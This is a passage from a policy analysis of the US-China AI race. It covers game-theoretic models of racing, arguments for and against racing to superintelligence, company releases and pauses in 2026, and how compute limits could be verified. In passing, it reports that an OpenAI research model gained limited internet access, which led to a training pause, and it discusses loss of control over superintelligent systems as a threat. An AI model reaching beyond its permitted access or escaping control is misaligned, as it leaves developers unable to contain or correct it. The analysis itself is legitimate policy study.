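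Leaks can also add dangers after the race, because a thief may remove the safeguards or copies may reach terrorists. Suppose that each leak brings a further 20% chance of disaster. With a 50% chance of a leak in both directions, the total risk is 14.5% if both states are careful and 32.5% if both are hasty, compared with 25% for two hasty states and no leaks. Joint care is only just stable, and each state would have to be 93% sure that the other will be careful, so the leaks would probably make things worse. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to race games could create conditions for cooperation.

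Even without theft, the loser of the race may later deploy its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes the race more dangerous, because each state's precautions prevent a smaller share of the total risk, so it has less reason to take them.

Theft before the race ends can make the leader less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with $e = 1$ and public abilities, a theft that cuts the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.3 also halves the leader's safety level. Constant sharing has the opposite effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every lab published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the two-state game, if copying cut a hasty state's chance of beating a careful one from 80% to 60%, care would be the better choice at any $v$. An occasional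 theft narrows the gap but still leaves both sides able to get ahead by rushing.

### Companies, repeated choices and mistaken beliefs

Private companies build most frontier models, and they may race even if their governments would prefer caution. Gan's model has three labs competing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. They rush through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder, and one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

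*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also accounts for states choosing more than once, by having two countries invest repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Suppose accelerating alone is worth a net 10 to a country in the year AGI arrives. If the chance that AGI won't arrive is 90% each year, mutual care is stable when care earns at least 1.1 more a year than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, care has to earn at least 10 more a year.

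A country may well earn less by developing AI carefully, since faster developers have better products to sell. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This can work if AGI is probably far off, if both countries earn more in the meantime when both are careful than when both accelerate, and if each can detect cheating. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less future income left to lose.

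None of these games includes a preventive attack, although Rendall and colleagues count war among the main dangers of a race. A laggard that could attack would have another alternative to losing, and a leader might hurry to finish before the laggard attacked.

Leaders can also misjudge $v$. Suppose that losing would actually be worth 0.9 to both states, so both should be careful. If one state's leaders believe it is worth only 0.3, they will choose haste. If the other state's leaders put it at 0.6 and know what their rival thinks, they will choose haste as well. Underestimating the danger also encourages haste. If leaders think a hasty winner causes disaster 10% of the time when the true figure is 25%, haste looks better to them whatever their rival does, as long as $v$ is below about 0.86.

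## Testing the arguments for and against racing

A lead in AI could make the world safer if the leader used it to slow down at dangerous moments. The American lead of six to nine months is probably too short for that, and racing may not lengthen it. The arguments against racing are strong when the goal is to reach superintelligence first, but weaker when applied to ordinary competition, which is mostly how the United States and China competed in 2026.

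People use "race" in more than one sense. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a racing state as one whose decisions about frontier AI aim mainly at reaching AGI first. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals.

### Using a lead to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He draws an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technical lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

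Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would also improve safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin. Washington could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses once American victory was certain. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse because either side could secretly break it and gain a decisive lead within months.

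By this standard the United States is closer to the tight race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but two-thirds of a nine-month lead and all of a six-month one. His remedy is to build faster and secure the laboratories. But if copying saves Chinese developers only a few months, preventing all copying would extend the American lead to perhaps a year.

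Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also assumes that China won't attack before the United States wins, and that Washington will give up some of its lead to work on safety. The second assumption looks doubtful. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's warning that if America paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A government that thinks this way will be reluctant to give up any of its lead.

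Supporters of racing also expect it to bring defences sooner. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the argument, safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and advanced models may eventually do much of the safety research themselves. Project Glasswing partly tested this argument in cyber security. It gave defenders a head start of some months, but maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the reported flaws by the end of November. Early access helps defenders only if they have time to act on what they find, and a race shortens that time.

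### Would faster progress bring clarity?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in the volume from RAND and Perry World House, that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather get through this period quickly. She expects AGI, once it exists, to reduce misunderstandings by helping governments simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

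How much a race would help depends on how long the period of uncertainty would otherwise last, and Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Suppose that each year of uncertainty carries a 1% risk of war. The total risk would be 14% over 15 years and 5% over five, so a race that cut 15 years to five would lower the risk by nine percentage points. But if the race itself raised the yearly risk to 3%, the total risk over five years would also be 14%.

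Miles Brundage, who argues against unrestrained competition in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, racing could shorten the wait only a little. At 1% a year, cutting the wait from three years to two saves one percentage point.

Kreps's argument also depends on moderate openness, such as published test results and visible computing facilities. She accepts that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stayed secretive. Faster progress did not bring much openness in 2026. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Shared simulations also look premature, because models gave inconsistent answers to a repeated crisis question in the test by Jensen and colleagues. Most of the benefits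 Kreps describes come from openness, which states could pursue without developing AI any faster.

### Assumptions that count against a race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the premises usually used to support it. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They could try to steal from it. If security prevented that, they would have more reason to attack.

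Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger, and reject them all:

- China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The project might stay secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide.
- China might expect to win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

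One argument against racing is that a system able to defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give a few people enormous power over their own country, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect. Chinese leaders have read American calls for "robust military superiority", a phrase from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

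The argument is weaker if its premises are only partly true. Suppose both governments see a 30% chance that superintelligence would bring dominance. That could be enough for one to speed up, but not enough for the other to risk nuclear war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they accept that a state can seek a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence.

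Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might provoke China into a serious effort and then lose a race that would not otherwise have happened. They also worry that the least careful developer could decide the outcome, and cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. That count overstates the number of real contenders, because the United States and China have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022.

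Much therefore depends on whether one state's restraint would influence the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a table of payoffs. In one version, each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, racing is never worse than restraint, whatever the rival does. Their case rests on the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose that China would hold back with a probability of 20% if the United States raced. American restraint would then pay only if it raised that probability above

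$$\frac{3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8}{3} \approx 47\%$$

Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, so 47% is not an estimate. But the calculation shows that opponents of racing need evidence that China would respond to restraint, as well as that racing is dangerous.

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow progress. This is sensible when nobody knows how a rival would respond, but it lets others set the pace of AI development.

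### Is there an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as comparable rivals increasing their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth was 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10%.

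In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of a budget of just over $700 billion. To raise the whole budget's growth from 4.5% to 10%, AI spending would have had to rise by nearly $40 billion in one year, to almost nine times its previous level. Scharre later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI's share was still only about 1%, and described an "adoption competition" between the two countries' militaries.

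The total is small but growing fast. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request, a narrower category, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. Military budgets also leave out the private investment that paid for models the armed forces have used, such as Claude. Scharre is right about the definition, but a competition that fails Wallace's test can still be dangerous.

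Scharre describes a security dilemma in which each side automates more of its forces to keep up with the other's speed, until neither can fully control the fighting. Automated trading has caused similar losses of control in financial markets, known as "flash crashes". War has no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading when prices move too fast.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and argues that almost everyone promoting it is American or linked to America. An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors shows how useful the idea has been to companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website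 funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The evidence about China matters more than the companies' motives, because a self-serving claim can still be true. Beijing's plans emphasise adoption, and Transformer finds no concerted move to pool the country's compute for a state AGI project. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave further reasons to think no race had begun: governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between countries and laboratories, and companies published many of their best models.

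By late 2026 these signs were more mixed, and neither the American nor the Chinese government was behaving as if the winner would take everything. American laboratories were guarding against spies and Washington had tightened its chip controls, but Moonshot still published its models' weights and approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200.

Talk of a race can help to create one. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, illustrate this with reactions to DeepSeek's success using the H800, Nvidia's weakened chip for China. American officials concluded that US export controls leaked and needed tightening. Chinese state media concluded that the controls had failed and that sanctions only drove Chinese companies to innovate. The same event gave both sides a reason to go further. Liu and Widder conclude that commentators do more than describe the race. That is true of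 the label, but the gap between the two countries' models and chips exists whatever people call it.

### Did earlier arms races cause wars?

Wallace's 1979 study seemed to show that arms races make disputes more likely to end in war. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with three of the other 71 (4%). Critics pointed out that many of the 23 came from the two world wars, because Wallace had counted each pair of enemies separately. Paul Diehl corrected for this in 1983 and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that about 77% of the wars did not follow one.

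Katzke and Futerman cite a 2005 study by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, who looked for arms races among long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute had followed. They too found that arms races made war more likely. But governments also buy weapons because they expect a war, so that expectation probably explains some of the connection. Britain and Germany fought after their naval race, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly despite a much longer nuclear arms race.

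The historical record supports the moderate claim that arms races increase the danger between states that are already hostile. It offers little guidance on loss of control over AI, because earlier weapons such as battleships could not act against their owners' wishes.

### What the companies did in 2026

Brundage gives the clearest evidence that competition reduces caution. In 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each had a policy allowing it to relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that experience explains some of the faster testing.

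AI companies released models more often in 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Commercial competition seems to explain this better than rivalry with China. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* considers revenue and market share the most reliable measures of success in the industry, and Google's main competitors for both are American. The timing also fits, since American companies kept releasing flagship models in the months when Chinese developers released only cheaper ones. This isn't conclusive, because companies plan releases months ahead and Kimi K3 had just alarmed the American companies.

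OpenAI showed that a leading company can pause training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a model must pass a review before staff can use it.

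OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, only 4% to 6% of the American lead over China. It was riskier relative to Google, which was about to release four models in seven weeks. A long pause would therefore hurt OpenAI's position among American companies well before it let China catch up. Neither rivalry nor ordinary sales pressure explains why the company stopped, though its fear of a damaging accident may have been partly commercial. OpenAI acted only after something had gone wrong, so the pause is weak evidence that it would stop as a precaution.

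The Axios report of 24 November is harder to interpret. It reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

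The staff knew the models better than outsiders did, though their opinions don't measure danger. Both companies were withholding products they could have sold, which counts against the view that competition forces every model onto the market. They had also continued to build such models, and could use them in their own research. This year's sales can't explain why they kept building them, but hope of later sales could, as could fear of falling behind another American or Chinese laboratory. The public evidence does not distinguish between these motives.

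Governments' motives are easier to identify. Chip controls cost American companies sales, so rivalry with China explains them much better than commerce does.

Organisations cut corners even without a foreign rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition because they were behind schedule. The condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. Ending the race with China would remove one source of pressure on AI developers, but they would still face pressure from investors, customers and budgets.

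### Smaller wars

Military AI can spread even if the great powers hold back, because armies can try it in other wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, question the usual assumption that such wars are a far less important source of catastrophe than a war between great powers. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

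They describe how these wars could speed up competition. Combat shows which AI systems work, and the lessons travel. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Great powers that see a rival's allies using a new weapon successfully have a reason to develop their own. Smaller wars could also draw great powers in directly, a risk that Kempkey and colleagues express as

$$P = R_{\text{war}} \times R_{\text{inv}} \times R_{\text{esc}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de}})$$

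where $R_{\text{war}}$ is how often smaller wars occur, $R_{\text{inv}}$ is the share in which great powers back opposing sides, $R_{\text{esc}}$ is the share of those that begin to escalate and $R_{\text{de}}$ is the share of escalations that leaders manage to stop. Suppose that three such wars begin each year, that great powers take opposing sides in 20% of them, and that 10% of those escalate. If leaders stop 95% of the escalations, the risk is 0.3% a year. If faster, more automated fighting reduces their success to 90%, the risk doubles. These figures are invented, but they show why a small loss of control over crises could matter. During the Cold War, leaders usually had hours to decide.

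Armed groups learn from wars too. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though only after this rise in attacks. Kempkey and colleagues stress that human skill has spread this way so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

They think smaller wars probably increase the risks of great-power war and catastrophic terrorism, but they regard the link to loss of control as speculative. They did not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they can't say how the two compare. They judge only the direction of each effect, not its size. All of their judgments depend on smaller states and armed groups obtaining capable AI, which open-weight models make fairly easy.

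### Facts, probabilities and values

Some of these disputes could end with better information, while others would continue even if everyone had the same evidence.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could change minds |
|---|---|---|
| Is Beijing trying to reach superintelligence first? | Fact | Signs that it is concentrating chips and researchers in one project |
| Do companies shorten safety tests to release sooner? | Fact | Internal records of what testers found and how long they had |
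| Would China hold back if the United States did? | Probability | Its response to small, visible acts of restraint |
| Would superintelligence bring dominance, or escape control? | Probability | Experience with more capable systems, perhaps too late |
| Is domination by a rival nearly as bad as human extinction? | Value | Argument, but no measurement |

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much can depend on values. Suppose that American leaders see a 10% chance of fatally losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. To simplify, suppose that the Chinese system would stay under control and give China dominance. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and Chinese dominance as a loss of $d$, building it is the better choice when

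$$0.2\,d > 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad d > 0.5$$

Two advisers who agree on every probability will still disagree if one sets $d$ at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. His view implies a very low $d$, while the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a value above 1.

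Aschenbrenner gives a serious reason to place a high value on winning the race. Past dictatorships eventually fell, but a ruler with obedient robot police and near-perfect surveillance might never lose power. The same reasoning applies to an American leader who gained such control, and Chinese leaders can make the same calculation by counting American dominance as the loss. Governments in Singapore or Brazil may see less difference between an American and a Chinese victory than Washington or Beijing does. They would then have less reason to accept a higher risk of disaster to determine which country wins.

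## Agreeing limits with a rival and checking compliance

Rivals can agree on many things while they compete, if each can check what the other does or if neither would gain much by cheating. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for incidents, but they published no limit on what either may build. Inspectors could probably check a limit on very large training runs, which need more chips and electricity than a state can easily hide. They would have little chance of checking limits on small runs, or on how an army uses a model it already has.

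### Four things to agree on

| Agreement | Who gains | What must be visible | How cheating would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both, mainly in a crisis | Only the messages and the evidence sent with them | Passing off an attack as an accident |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Both, if it makes accidental war less likely | Software and procedures inside weapons and command posts | Faster reactions in battle |
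| Action against misuse by third parties | Both, and most other states | Arrests, shared warnings, rules for DNA suppliers and AI companies | Tolerating criminals who attack only the rival |
| Limits on training | Both if the training is dangerous; otherwise it depends on the limit | Chips, electricity and the work data centres do | Getting a better model while the rival holds back |

An incident channel is the easiest to agree because neither side gives anything up. Suppose that an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in another, and the victim sees a 20% chance that this was an accident. The first government then calls to say that it was. If governments make such calls after 90% of real accidents and 30% of deliberate attacks, the victim should now put the chance of an accident at

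$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%$$

Evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agent's logs, would help more. If only 5% of attackers could produce it, the chance that the government is innocent would rise to 82%. Without any call, that chance would fall from 20% to about 3%, so an innocent government that was slow to call would look guilty.

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is much harder to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the setting when a war starts. This difficulty matters less for nuclear launches, because most leaders want to keep that decision for themselves. Even if a military keeps the promise, it may not gain much safety, because an officer who approves a thousand targets in a day may have checked very few of them.

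The American and Chinese governments both have reasons to act against third parties that misuse AI. A paper from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory. It also warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. But a rule against releasing open-weight models, which many attackers use, would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing might therefore see such a rule as a way to protect American companies from competition.

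### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no major agreement or concrete result from it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thought it remarkable that more than two years had passed without a second. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

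The US and Chinese governments each published a text after Xi's visit to Washington in September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House text establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

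"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text isn't limited to systems far more capable than humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version doesn't use it. Neither government seems to have announced that the November exchange took place.

The incident channel is also undefined. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, writes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum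 may prove just as useful as the channel in a crisis.

The public record of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is weaker because most of the AI commitments come from officials' remarks:

- **Published Chinese account.** Xinhua's Russian-language report has Xi saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The sentence does not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.
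- **Trump's account.** Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The stronger phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a news summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and an assessor shouldn't treat it as the wording of an agreement.
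- **The Treasury secretary's account.** Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

Describing the understanding on military decisions, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would cover a single drone firing at a truck. He then spoke of "major military actions", which would leave smaller ones to machines. He did not say whether the human must approve an action or only supervise it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now it is known from one American official's account of a conversation, though his account fits Xi's general call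 for human control.

Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi has called for shared international rules and technical standards. An agreement between only the United States and China is compatible with Trump's position, but an international inspectorate probably isn't. Under a bilateral agreement, Singapore and Brazil would have little say in rules that affected their own data centres.

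The talks could also stop suddenly. They grew out of trade negotiations, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modelling an AI dialogue on the US and Chinese militaries' regular consultations on safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The channel closed when relations worsened, which is when governments most need one.

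### Counting chips and watts

A limit on AI training can work only if each side can detect a serious breach in time to respond. American negotiators applied roughly this standard to nuclear treaties in the 1980s. Inspectors could miss small violations as long as they found a large one before it changed the military balance. A state that found a breach could resume its own training, tighten chip controls or, at much greater risk, sabotage its rival's project.

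**Power use** is the easiest sign to observe from outside. An Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. For a large site and a small one, this gives

$$100{,}000 \times 1.4 \text{ kW} = 140 \text{ MW} \qquad 2{,}000 \times 1.4 \text{ kW} = 2.8 \text{ MW}$$

The large site uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. It needs heavy power lines and a big cooling plant, which satellites can photograph. The small site uses about as much as a large hospital and could fit inside a factory that already has a power supply that size.

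A small site can still do useful work. With 2,000 chips, it could complete the main training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 58 days, but it would need 12.5 years to match what 100,000 similar chips can do in three months. A state could divide the larger job among fifty such sites, but it would have to obtain 100,000 chips undetected and connect the sites with fast data links.

**Chip records** make that harder. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so a register could follow each one from the factory to its owner. Inspectors wouldn't need to check them all. If a company had secretly moved 2,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, a check of 150 at random would have a

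$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

chance of finding at least one missing. The company might say that the missing chip had broken, so inspectors would need to see broken chips too. The larger problem is chips that never entered the register, such as smuggled ones. A register without Chinese factories would also miss a growing share of the total.

**Inspections** are necessary because a rival can't tell what a data centre is doing from its chips or electricity use. The same 140 megawatts could be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could examine the wiring without seeing any model weights. Conventional large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while chips serving customers can work in small separate groups. But reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate a model's attempts at problems, which looks a lot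 like serving customers, so inspectors who look only at the wiring could miss an important part of training. They would learn more if they also read the computer logs, but the host might reasonably suspect them of spying.

Whistle-blowers can reveal what inspectors are not allowed to see. If a secret project employs 500 people and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. With 20 people the chance is 10%, and as AI does more of the research, fewer people know about the project. Information also leaks more openly from American laboratories than from Chinese ones, as the November reports of staff fears at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest. Washington would therefore worry that whistle-blowers would expose American breaches more reliably than Chinese ones. Offering rewards or asylum could reduce the difference, but Beijing would probably call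 this recruiting spies.

Using these methods together, states could check limits on building large data centres, on the number of chips in them and, less reliably, on single training runs that use tens of thousands of chips. They could not reliably check limits on small training runs, distillation or research into better AI methods.

Even a checkable limit wouldn't work for long without changes. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, then after about three and a half years 2,000 chips could do what 100,000 do now. The parties would have to lower the limit as methods improved, and at some point the permitted runs would be too small to detect.

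### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Nuclear checks like this one depend on physical measurements that trained experts on both sides can confirm. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no equivalent test that can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

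The nuclear comparison holds best for chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, and a large programme needs a lot of them. Inspectors would check chips much as nuclear inspectors check uranium, by comparing what a state declares with what they can count.

Inspectors cannot verify that a state has destroyed every copy of an AI model. With a missile, they can watch engineers dismantle it, and building another takes time and money. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive, so its owner can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy. An agreement to destroy a dangerous model would therefore rest on trust, which is a good reason to set limits before training.

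Civilian use also makes compliance harder to check. Inspectors can concentrate on a fairly small number of nuclear sites, but companies use the same AI chips for medical research, advertising and military planning. Most of the chips belong to private firms with commercial secrets to protect. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes faster than diplomats can usually negotiate. They suggest that it may be too early for arms control and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. The September dialogue and incident channel are measures of this kind.

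Nuclear diplomacy also shows how hard it is for unequal powers to agree. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks. Reuters reports that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. China could make the same argument about compute. A freeze would preserve America's sevenfold lead, while an equal limit at China's present level would require the United States to give up six-sevenths of its total. A limit on the size of a single training run would be easier for both to accept, because it would not fix either country's total.

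### Do talks help the follower catch up?

The leader may worry that it will lose its advantage through talks. The follower could learn useful methods from technical exchanges, and the leader might relax its chip controls to keep the talks going. A limit could also hold the leader back while the follower continued to improve. Bessent argues that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks.

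The worry is weakest for incident channels and action against third parties. A state can warn its rival that an agent has escaped a test without revealing how to build the agent. China Daily has published a Chinese version of this argument, that cooperation on shared risks such as AI-enabled cybercrime "is not a concession". Sharing details of a newly discovered software flaw carries some risk, because the recipient could exploit it before others fix it, so the two sides could begin by sharing information about attacks already under way. Talks also did not lead Washington to soften its chip policy in November, since it tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

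The objection is largely right about a fixed limit on training. If both countries agreed not to go beyond today's best American model, a follower seven months behind could catch up in that time. If they instead agreed to advance half as fast, the follower would need 14 months to cover the same distance. American planners should therefore prefer a shared slowdown and Chinese planners a fixed limit, unless both fear a disaster enough to want a pause for their own sake.

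The two sides could compromise on a ceiling that the leader would reach in a year. At the present pace, the leader would keep its seven-month lead for that year, then lose it over the next seven months as its rival caught up. Washington would have to decide whether keeping both sides from building models above the ceiling was worth giving up its lead in models below it.
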